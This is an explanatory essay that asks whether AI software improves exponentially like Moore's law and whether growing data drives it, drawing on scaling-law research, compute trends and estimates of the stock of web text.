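# Does AI software improve exponentially, as Moore's law says of chips, and is growing data the cause?

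## The claim that AI software improves like computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years for most of the law's history. More components per chip made computers faster and cheaper, so the law became the standard example of exponential improvement, in which a technology improves by a constant factor each year rather than a constant amount. Many people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) assume that its software, meaning the methods and data behind an AI system, also improves exponentially, in addition to any gains from hardware. One proposed explanation is that the world's data grows exponentially and AI improves with it.

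### What Moore observed

Moore's original point was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the expense of the silicon and the packaging over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number. Moore put that number at about 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and wrote that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975, although his graph had only five points.

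The forecast came true. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the sources of the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness" in circuits and devices, which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore expected it to run out, with perhaps another factor of four left. Moore therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade. Moore later told a chip conference that it lengthened almost at once, because the memory chips expected to keep up the old pace for a few more years never worked out. Cleverness is the closest chip equivalent of a better algorithm, so this history gives some reason to doubt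 that Moore's law can be extended to software.

The popular figure of 18 months came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, not from Moore. House was estimating the performance of processors, which rose somewhat faster than the number of components.

Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law is really several laws, which replaced one another as the industry changed, and that these revisions make it look like a single accurate prediction. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore called it in one respect a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so. By then the industry was spending some $20 to $30 billion a year on research. Accounts differ on how early this began. In Fortune's *Intel's Gordon Moore and Andy Grove* (2002), Moore recalled that the law did not drive the company at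 first. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Intel and at Moore's previous employer, Fairchild, presents it as a tool that Moore designed to push innovation and sell chips, and then promoted because Intel needed its suppliers to keep pace. On either account, Moore's law is an observed regularity that held for decades in good part because the industry invested to keep it true. A straight line in the data on AI could have the same origin, in which case it would last about as long as the investment did.

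### Constant factors, doubling times and log scales

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its size. The word does not mean "very fast": a savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially. If a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has reached

x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ

and its doubling time in years is log 2 / log g. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log g, which is the equation of a straight line. This is why charts of exponential growth usually have a log scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A constant growth factor then shows up as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

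| Rate | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x in two years (1.41x a year) | 24 months | 5.7x |
| 1.57x a year | about 18 months | 9.5x |
| 3x a year | about 7.6 months | 243x |
| 10x a year | about 3.6 months | 100,000x |
| 13x a year | about 3.2 months | about 371,000x |

If software improves 3x a year, someone who assumes it follows Moore's law will underestimate the improvement over five years by a factor of more than 40.

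A straight line on a log scale is also limited evidence of exponential growth. Growth along an S-curve, which eventually levels off, is close to exponential at first, so a few years of data are often not enough to distinguish the two. Moore himself said that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever".

### Three claims that people run together

"AI software follows a Moore's law" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

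The efficiency claim is that the computation developers need to reach a given capability falls by a constant factor each year. The capability claim is that what the best systems can do grows exponentially. The data claim is that exponential growth in the supply of data causes one or both of these trends.

The efficiency claim can hold while the capability claim fails. Suppose a system's score on some test rises by one point whenever the computation behind it grows tenfold. If efficiency improves tenfold every year and nothing else changes, the score rises by one point a year, which is linear growth rather than exponential. The capability claim also requires a unit in which "twice as capable" means something. Progress in chips could be measured by counting components, but AI capability has no such natural unit. Both claims could also be true even if data growth contributed little, for instance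 if most of the gains came from better ways of training on the same data.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which developers tune a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Researchers usually attribute its progress to three inputs: computation (or "compute"), algorithms and data. Compute is the easiest to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In practice, researchers count only the final training run, because developers seldom publish how much compute their experiments used.

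The research group Epoch AI collected such counts for more than 120 milestone systems since the 1950s in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and about every 6 months after that. For the most advanced language models, which produce and interpret text, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 update) puts the growth since 2020 at 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

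The exponential growth in training compute comes more from higher spending than from anything resembling Moore's law. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 1.49x a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen by 3.5x a year. Multiplied together, these give about 5x a year, which roughly matches the growth in training compute, though the match is partly luck because the periods differ. On a log scale, about a quarter of that growth comes from cheaper computation and most of the rest from bigger budgets.

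Algorithms and data are harder to count, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. This requires measuring how good a model is, often by its loss, which is lower for better models. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to 0.69.

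The compute-equivalent gain of a newer method over an older one is the training compute the older method needs to reach a given level of capability, divided by the training compute the newer one needs to reach the same level. Capability can be measured by loss or in some other way. Effective compute is the training compute a developer actually used, multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its software.

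Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, and two years later trains another with 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 25 times as many, in line with growth of 5x a year. If its software has also improved by 3x a year, a gain of 9x over the two years, the new model's effective compute is 25 × 9 = 225 times that of the old one. With the old software, the developer would have needed 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations to do as well. An outsider who sees only the two models' scores can't directly tell how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software.

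An Epoch AI newsletter essay on software progress discusses weaknesses in these definitions. Multiplying by a single gain assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which isn't always true. In one comparison between the LSTM, an older type of neural network, and the Transformer, the design behind current language models, the gain was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, lets a small model reach a known level of capability with very little compute. This counts as a large gain, but it doesn't help the developer with the biggest budget surpass the best existing model, so effective compute overstates its value at the frontier.

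Many papers use "algorithmic progress" for every reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, including reductions that come from better data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better methods, while software progress covers both methods and data. The distinction matters for the claim that growing data is the cause, because an estimate that combines methods and data cannot show how much each contributed.

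### Who has made the claim

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broadest version of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He described technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. He argued that the "returns" of such a process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, increase exponentially. In his account, any particular technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limits. He applied this to Moore's law too, which he expected to end by 2019, and counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators.

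In Kurzweil's mathematical model, V is the power of computers and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both knowledge and power grow exponentially. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, it would grow linearly. Kurzweil considers the assumption conservative, since independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects, but his main evidence for it in the essay is how well the model fits the history of hardware.

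The evidence for software is much thinner. Kurzweil claims in a heading that the price-performance of software improves exponentially, but he gives only one example, speech recognition programs at three dates. In 1985 such a program cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in 1995 it cost $500 and had 10,000, and in 2000 it cost $50 and had 100,000. Words per dollar rose 100-fold in the first ten years and another 100-fold in the next five, or about 1.6x a year and then 2.5x. Two intervals are not enough to establish a curve. The computers that ran these programs also improved enormously over the same years, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better software. It rates accuracy, which is what most users would care about, only as "poor", "fair" or "good".

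Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a narrower and more careful claim in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025 that is often cited for its comparison with chips. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months, against 2x every 18 months for Moore's law (House's figure again). This resembles the efficiency claim, although the price also reflects hardware, competition and the cost of running a model after its training. Altman also wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", where the resources are chiefly training compute, data and the compute for running the model. If that is right, exponentially growing resources produce only linear gains in intelligence, though Altman calls the social and economic value of those gains "super-exponential". The post therefore supports a version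 of the efficiency claim but, read literally, contradicts the capability claim.

Forecasters tend to build the efficiency claim into their models as an assumption. Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that its author did so in an earlier paper, which treated software progress as exponential and dependent on time alone. This implies that all laboratories have equally good software at any given moment, which the essay calls "clearly false". The assumed rate of software progress can greatly change a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, a prominent forecast of when AI will match the full range of human abilities, originally had a median date of around 2050. Epoch AI relays an argument that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra had set software progress too low. The rate also matters in the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway acceleration, as in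 the scenario *AI 2027*.

### The data-growth argument

Neither Kurzweil nor Altman names data growth as the engine. For Kurzweil the cause is feedback between generations of tools, and for Altman data is one resource among several. The thought that data drives the rest has an obvious appeal all the same, because machine learning does run on data, and data has, as the 2022 compute study put it, become "increasingly available" since the arrival of "big data". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

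1. The amount of data in the world grows exponentially.
2. More data gives better models.
3. Data is the scarcest input to machine learning, so its growth sets the pace.
4. The growth of data will last.

Conclusion: the capability of AI grows exponentially, and will go on doing so.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because premise 2 doesn't specify how much better the models get. If every doubling of the data adds the same small improvement, then data that grows exponentially produces only steady progress, as Altman's logarithm would imply.

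The word "data" is also ambiguous. Premise 1 is most plausible for everything that people and machines record, including video, server logs, sensor readings and many copies of the same files. Premise 3 concerns the much smaller stock from which a model can learn something useful. The argument needs both premises to be about the same data, because growth in the total is weak evidence of growth in the useful part.

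The growth in training compute also counts against premise 3. Developers have raised the training compute of their best models by 5x a year, which they would hardly have done if data alone were holding models back, because extra compute would then have improved them very little. They evidently find that compute limits them too. Data may have been plentiful while compute was catching up, and may become the scarce input later, but in that case data growth cannot explain the progress so far.

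On premise 4, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, lists a data shortage among the things that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030. It says progress could equally plausibly continue at its recent rate or speed up. The report also finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Companies commission or build much of the data for that stage, and Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If useful data keeps growing because of this spending, its growth depends on the companies' budgets, much as Moore's law depended on chip makers' budgets.

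## What theory predicts when training data grows exponentially

The data-growth argument assumes that more data gives better models and that data is the scarcest input. Researchers began arguing for both claims around 2001, when the web already held hundreds of billions of words but most language programs still learned from a million or fewer.

### The early case for more data

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tried to improve a grammar checker by training existing methods on more text before inventing new ones. The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the training examples. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on increasingly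 large portions. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text and had not levelled off at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its resources between developing algorithms and collecting text.

They also found that adding text eventually stopped helping when the trained programs labelled it themselves. Programs trained on a million correctly labelled words had an accuracy of 96.2% on "then" and "than". Adding 100 million words of self-labelled text raised this to 97.2%, but adding 500 million lowered it to 95.9%. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

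Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned the idea into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of unfiltered, error-filled web text, and they argued that the size of this data outweighed its flaws. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They gave no growth rate, and one of their examples suggests a threshold instead of a smooth curve. A program that filled holes in photographs worked poorly with thousands of photos to copy from and quite well with millions.

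Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, asked whether performance would double if the data grew 10 or 100 times, and found that it rose far less. They trained image-recognition networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from an internal Google collection and tested them on tasks such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose logarithmically, so multiplying the data by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. Training on 300 million images instead of the 1.2 million in ImageNet, the standard public collection, raised the score on one detection test from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. Sun and colleagues called such improvements "modest" for exponential increases in data.

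Their starting point also poses a problem for the data-growth argument. Image recognition had improved a great deal over the preceding five years, as chips became faster and networks larger, even though the biggest dataset in common use had stayed at about a million images.

The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued most directly that data is the scarcest input, in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016). For each of six well-known advances, he calculated how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time.

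| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object classification, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The gap is large, but Wissner-Gross concluded only that datasets "might have been limiting factors". Even that is hard to infer from six cases he picked himself. All six are successes, so the table can't show how many large datasets produced no success. He also dated the two columns differently. He dated each algorithm from the first publication of its ancestor, although the winning system used a later variant, but he dated Watson's documents from their latest update. A collection that someone keeps updating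 will always look new by that measure. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games that the program plays to produce its own experience, so compute limits how much it can learn from them.

Growth in compute complicates the other cases as well. If an algorithm was 18 years old when a suitable dataset appeared, computers had also been getting faster for those 18 years. At the pre-2010 pace of one doubling every 20 months, the compute used for training grew about 1,800-fold in that time.

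The most important case since 2016 doesn't fit the pattern well either. When OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, its key algorithm, the Transformer, was three years old. Even if Wissner-Gross was right about all six cases, they would show that breakthroughs need the right dataset, not that progress tracks the volume of data. ImageNet, for example, mattered enormously but hardly grew.

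### A formula for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan (2020) later measured the relationship directly and found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

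L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

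Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. This showed in the error bars, which were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

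| Fit | E | A | B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

A third fit, to a different collection of web text, supports the higher data exponent. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that a and b are equal and estimated both at 0.353.

### How fast the data term falls

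Suppose the training data doubles every T years, so that D = D₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. The data term is then

B/Dᵇ = (B/D₀ᵇ) · 2^(−bt/T)

The data term has halved when bt/T = 1, or t = T/b. If b = 0.28 and data doubles every year, the term halves every 3.6 years. With the replication's value of 0.366, it halves every 2.7 years. Exponential growth in data therefore makes one part of the loss decline exponentially, but at a much slower rate.

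Because that decline approaches zero, each tenfold increase in data buys less than the one before:

| Training tokens | Data term (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Data term (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| 10¹² | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| 10¹³ | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.049 | 0.016 |

In the original fit, increasing the training data from 10¹² to 10¹³ tokens lowers the loss by 0.085. The next tenfold increase adds 90 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion, but lowers the loss by only 0.045. In the replication, the two reductions are 0.048 and 0.021.

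These returns differ from the logarithmic ones that Sun and colleagues reported, which would turn exponential data growth into linear improvement. Under a power law with b = 0.28, each doubling of the data removes about 18% of what remains in the data term, so each step is smaller than the last. The two patterns are easy to confuse over a short range, and Sun and colleagues had only four dataset sizes, the largest 30 times the smallest. A test score also can't grow logarithmically forever, because it can't exceed 100%.

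Researchers disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and found that its recommended split of compute between model and data held up. Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative formula in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the alternative cut the error in extrapolating to more data by more than half. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that the choice of curve and fitting procedure can change a study's conclusions.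 The halving times of 2.7 and 3.6 years are therefore rough, especially for datasets far larger than any in the fits.

### From loss to capability

The formula predicts loss, so applying it to the data-growth argument, which is about capability, requires a rule for converting loss into capability. The shape of the predicted capability growth depends almost entirely on that rule.

The case most favourable to the argument is a model so large that the model-size term in its loss is negligible. Data doubles every year and b is 0.28, so the reducible loss halves every 3.6 years. If capability is the total fall in loss, it levels off, because a model trained on 10¹² tokens can lower its loss by only another 0.18. If each halving of the reducible loss adds one point of capability, capability grows linearly. If capability is the inverse of the reducible loss, it grows exponentially and doubles every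 3.6 years. That is slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, although a steeper rule, such as the inverse square, would make it faster. Loss measurements are consistent with all three rules, so they can't show which is right.

The gains in the table are larger than they look. Loss is an average of logarithms over single tokens, so small differences compound over a passage. A model whose loss is 0.085 lower gives a typical 100-token passage about 5,000 times the probability (e^8.5). Only tests of mathematics or writing software can show whether that makes the model noticeably better at them. Some tasks may also have thresholds, as with the photographs of Halevy and colleagues, and on those a smooth fall in loss would produce a sudden jump in what the model can do.

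### When data is the limiting input

Under Premise 3, data is the rate-limiting input, so adding more of the other inputs achieves little. In the formula, this is a matter of degree, because the model term and the data term are added together.

Two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, illustrate this. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the replication's constants, its model term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so limited data raised its loss much more than limited size did. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and its reducible loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.18 for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU,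 a large multiple-choice exam.

The text that Chinchilla needed already existed, so its result doesn't support premise 3. Developers had been using too little of that text, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had advised them to spend a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Several of the largest models of the time trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of their size. In 2022 developers learned how to train models better, and that is an improvement in algorithms.

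If Chinchilla's size stayed fixed, unlimited text would lower its loss by only 0.075, because the data term would fall to zero but the model term would stay at 0.081. The first tenfold increase in data would achieve more than half of that reduction. If the text instead stayed fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.081.

Image recognition shows the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues moved from ImageNet to 300 million images, a 50-layer network gained 1.87 points on object detection and a 152-layer network gained 3. An earlier study had seen performance level off at 100 million images, but Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), which reviewed work on two such large collections, noted that every paper found model capacity to be a bottleneck.

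Data also costs compute to use. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed compute budget C, doubling the data means halving the model's size. Beyond an optimal amount, more data makes the result worse, so a developer already at that amount gains nothing when the world's supply of similar text doubles. Under this formula, growth in data cannot drive progress by itself, because someone also has to pay for the compute to process it.

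Hoffmann and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, parameters and training tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion, and the replication supports this. Multiplying both by k multiplies compute by k², so data should grow as the square root of compute. Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year, so data should grow about 2.2x a year (√5 ≈ 2.24), or about 56x over five years. With the replication's constants, a developer who increases both parameters and data at this rate cuts the reducible loss by about a quarter each year.

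Actual data needs may be higher. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers therefore deliberately train small models on far more text than that ratio suggests. If the ratio keeps rising, data has to grow faster than the square root of compute.

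Whichever term falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the reducible loss. If compute keeps growing 5x a year but usable data grows only 1.2x a year, the data term will take more than ten years to halve, and larger models will help less and less. Premise 3 could come true in this way. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected language models to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. But data would then limit progress because it was growing too slowly, and the data-growth argument holds only if data is both scarce and still growing exponentially. Both can be true only if the useful supply grows steadily but more slowly than developers would like, and progress would then slow to the pace of the data term.

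### Choosing data instead of collecting more

These predictions assume that each new token is about as useful as the last. A random sample of text or images contains a lot of repetition, and a developer who could pick out the informative examples might reduce a model's error much faster than a power law would.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) calculated how much selecting training examples can help a perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer ranks the examples by difficulty and keeps only the hardest, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. If that held as data grew exponentially over time, error would fall faster than exponentially.

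To improve on the ordinary power law, the developer has to discard a larger share of the data as the collection grows, since keeping a fixed fraction leads back to that law. The ranking of examples also has to be nearly perfect. Sorscher and colleagues measured its error as the angle between the ranking model and the true rule. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. With a small collection, it is better to keep the easy examples, because keeping the hardest ones does harm.

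They found better-than-power-law curves in real image networks as well, but the savings on ImageNet were much smaller. Most ranking methods that had worked on small datasets did poorly there, and the best let them discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that all methods that score examples one at a time break down once a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, which is where the exponential gains should appear.

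When developers select their training data, error falls exponentially with the number of examples they keep, and keeping more good examples requires a much larger pool to choose from. Selection saves training compute, but it has not been shown to make error fall exponentially with the amount of data collected, which the data-growth argument requires.

### Where the exponents come from

The halving time is T/b, so doubling b would halve it. Better methods could raise b if its value depends on current methods rather than on language itself. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that it does, and urged future researchers to raise both exponents.

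Recent theory attributes the scaling law for models more to language itself. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. The paper then derives a power law for how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. With further assumptions, it derives another for how the information in a passage grows with its length, and then the scaling law for models. There are always rarer things to learn, and the rarer they are, the more text it takes to encounter them. The argument explains why a power law appears but doesn't determine its exponent.

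Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for models limited by data. They needed two measurements of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Roughly, more data lets a model detect fainter and more distant links, and the second measurement shows how much these links improve prediction. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents they measured when they trained two kinds of language model on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

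If this holds at the scale of the largest models, a developer working with ordinary text can't expect a better network design to change b much. Better methods could still lower the loss at every amount of data, or reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but doubling the text would still remove about the same fraction of the data term. Changing that fraction would take text with different statistics. The evidence so far comes from two small collections, and Cagnetta and colleagues trained two kinds of model, both Transformers, so a very different way of learning might still do better.

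## How much data exists, and whether it can keep growing

If the exponent in the loss formula comes largely from language itself, the data term can fall faster only if the supply of data grows faster. How fast the supply grows depends on which data one counts.

### Everything that people and machines record

The best-known estimates of the world's data come from the market research firm IDC. Nobody can count all the data directly, so IDC starts with the devices that produce it. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), sponsored by the hard drive maker Seagate, estimated how many devices were in use in more than 70 categories, from phones to petrol pumps, and applied rates at which they create, capture and copy data. It estimated a total of 33 zettabytes for 2018 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) and forecast 175 zettabytes for 2025, which is growth of 27% a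 year.

IDC's 2018 forecast for 2025 now looks too low, if anything. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) gives IDC's figure for 2025 as 6.9 petabytes per second, or about 218 zettabytes over the year. IDC has revised its model since 2018, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. IDC now forecasts 17.1 petabytes per second for 2029, which implies growth of about 25% a year and a doubling every three years.

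By these estimates, the world's data grows exponentially, at 25% a year, but more slowly than the number of components on a chip did under Moore's law. If useful training data grew at the same rate, the data term in the loss formula would take 8 to 11 years to halve.

Most of the total is also useless for training. It includes copies, and Larini estimates that one-tenth of it is original. IDC's 2021 press release, *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*, estimated that people and companies kept less than 2% of 2020's data into 2021. The world's storage capacity was 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of the data created or copied that year, and IDC expected capacity to grow more slowly than data. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) still describes storage expansion in terms of "uncertainty and restraint".

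### Text that people have written

Language models learn mostly from a far smaller stock, the public text on the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated its size from three numbers. Google's index contained about 250 billion web pages, an average page held about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the stock was 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. That is about 2 petabytes, an amount of data the world produces every 0.3 seconds at IDC's rate for 2025.

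Filtering experiments suggested that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is enough to train a model without much loss of performance. Training on the same text several times can be as useful as training once on up to five times as much text. Adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

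This stock grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade even though people keep adding pages, perhaps because new pages roughly replace the ones that disappear. The average page gets 2% to 4% longer each year, the number of internet users grows at a similar rate, and the number of tweets per user has been roughly constant. From such evidence, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as showing roughly linear growth.

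If each person writes about as much every year as the year before, the stock of text should grow linearly. In 2024, people added an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens, including text on closed platforms and in private messages, to a total stock of about 3,100 trillion. Once most of the world is online, people add a similar amount each year to a larger stock, so the percentage growth falls. Even if the stock grew by a steady 10% a year, the data term would take 20 to 26 years to halve.

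### When training sets catch up with the stock

Developers' use of text has grown much faster than the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable language models had grown 2.4x a year since 2010. They estimated when a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text by averaging an extrapolation of this trend with a projection based on future compute. The median estimate was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the date would move to 2027.

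An earlier version of the study, from 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated that about 10 trillion tokens of such text existed, much of it from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. The estimate later grew fivefold because research found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections. It grew by another factor of two to five because developers were found to be able to reuse text.

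The web hardly grew in those two years, so nearly all of the increase came from learning to use it better. Another increase that large would require another discovery about how to use it.

Because demand for data grows exponentially, errors in the estimated stock have less effect on the forecast of when it will run out. If demand grows 2.4x a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer.

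Training sets have since stayed close to the trend, at least until 2025. Epoch AI gives a faster overall rate for language models, 3.7x a year, but its list begins in 2010 with models trained on a few million words. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 370 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion in April 2025, an increase of 2.5x a year. That is slightly more than the 2.2x that balanced scaling would require. If training sets grow 2.4x a year from Qwen3's size, they will reach 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026, 300 trillion in the autumn of 2027 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029. One entry in Epoch AI's table, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is 150 trillion, but the table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so the larger number may not reliably indicate the trend.

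Several models described in 2026 were trained on less text than Qwen3. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports 7.1 trillion tokens, all from openly documented datasets, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 10.6 trillion, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) reports 23.5 trillion, including two passes over a curated collection of one trillion. None of these models comes from a leading laboratory, and the leading laboratories rarely publish such numbers, so it is not known whether the largest training sets are still growing at the old rate.

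### Repeating text and looking for more

The simplest way to get more from a fixed stock of text is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that further passes quickly lose their value. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still treats this as the standard result. A fivefold gain from repetition covers less than two years of growth at 2.4x a year, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes that gain.

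More compute doesn't remove the limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models on just 200 million tokens without limiting compute. After enough passes over the data, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training text that made it worse at predicting new text. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

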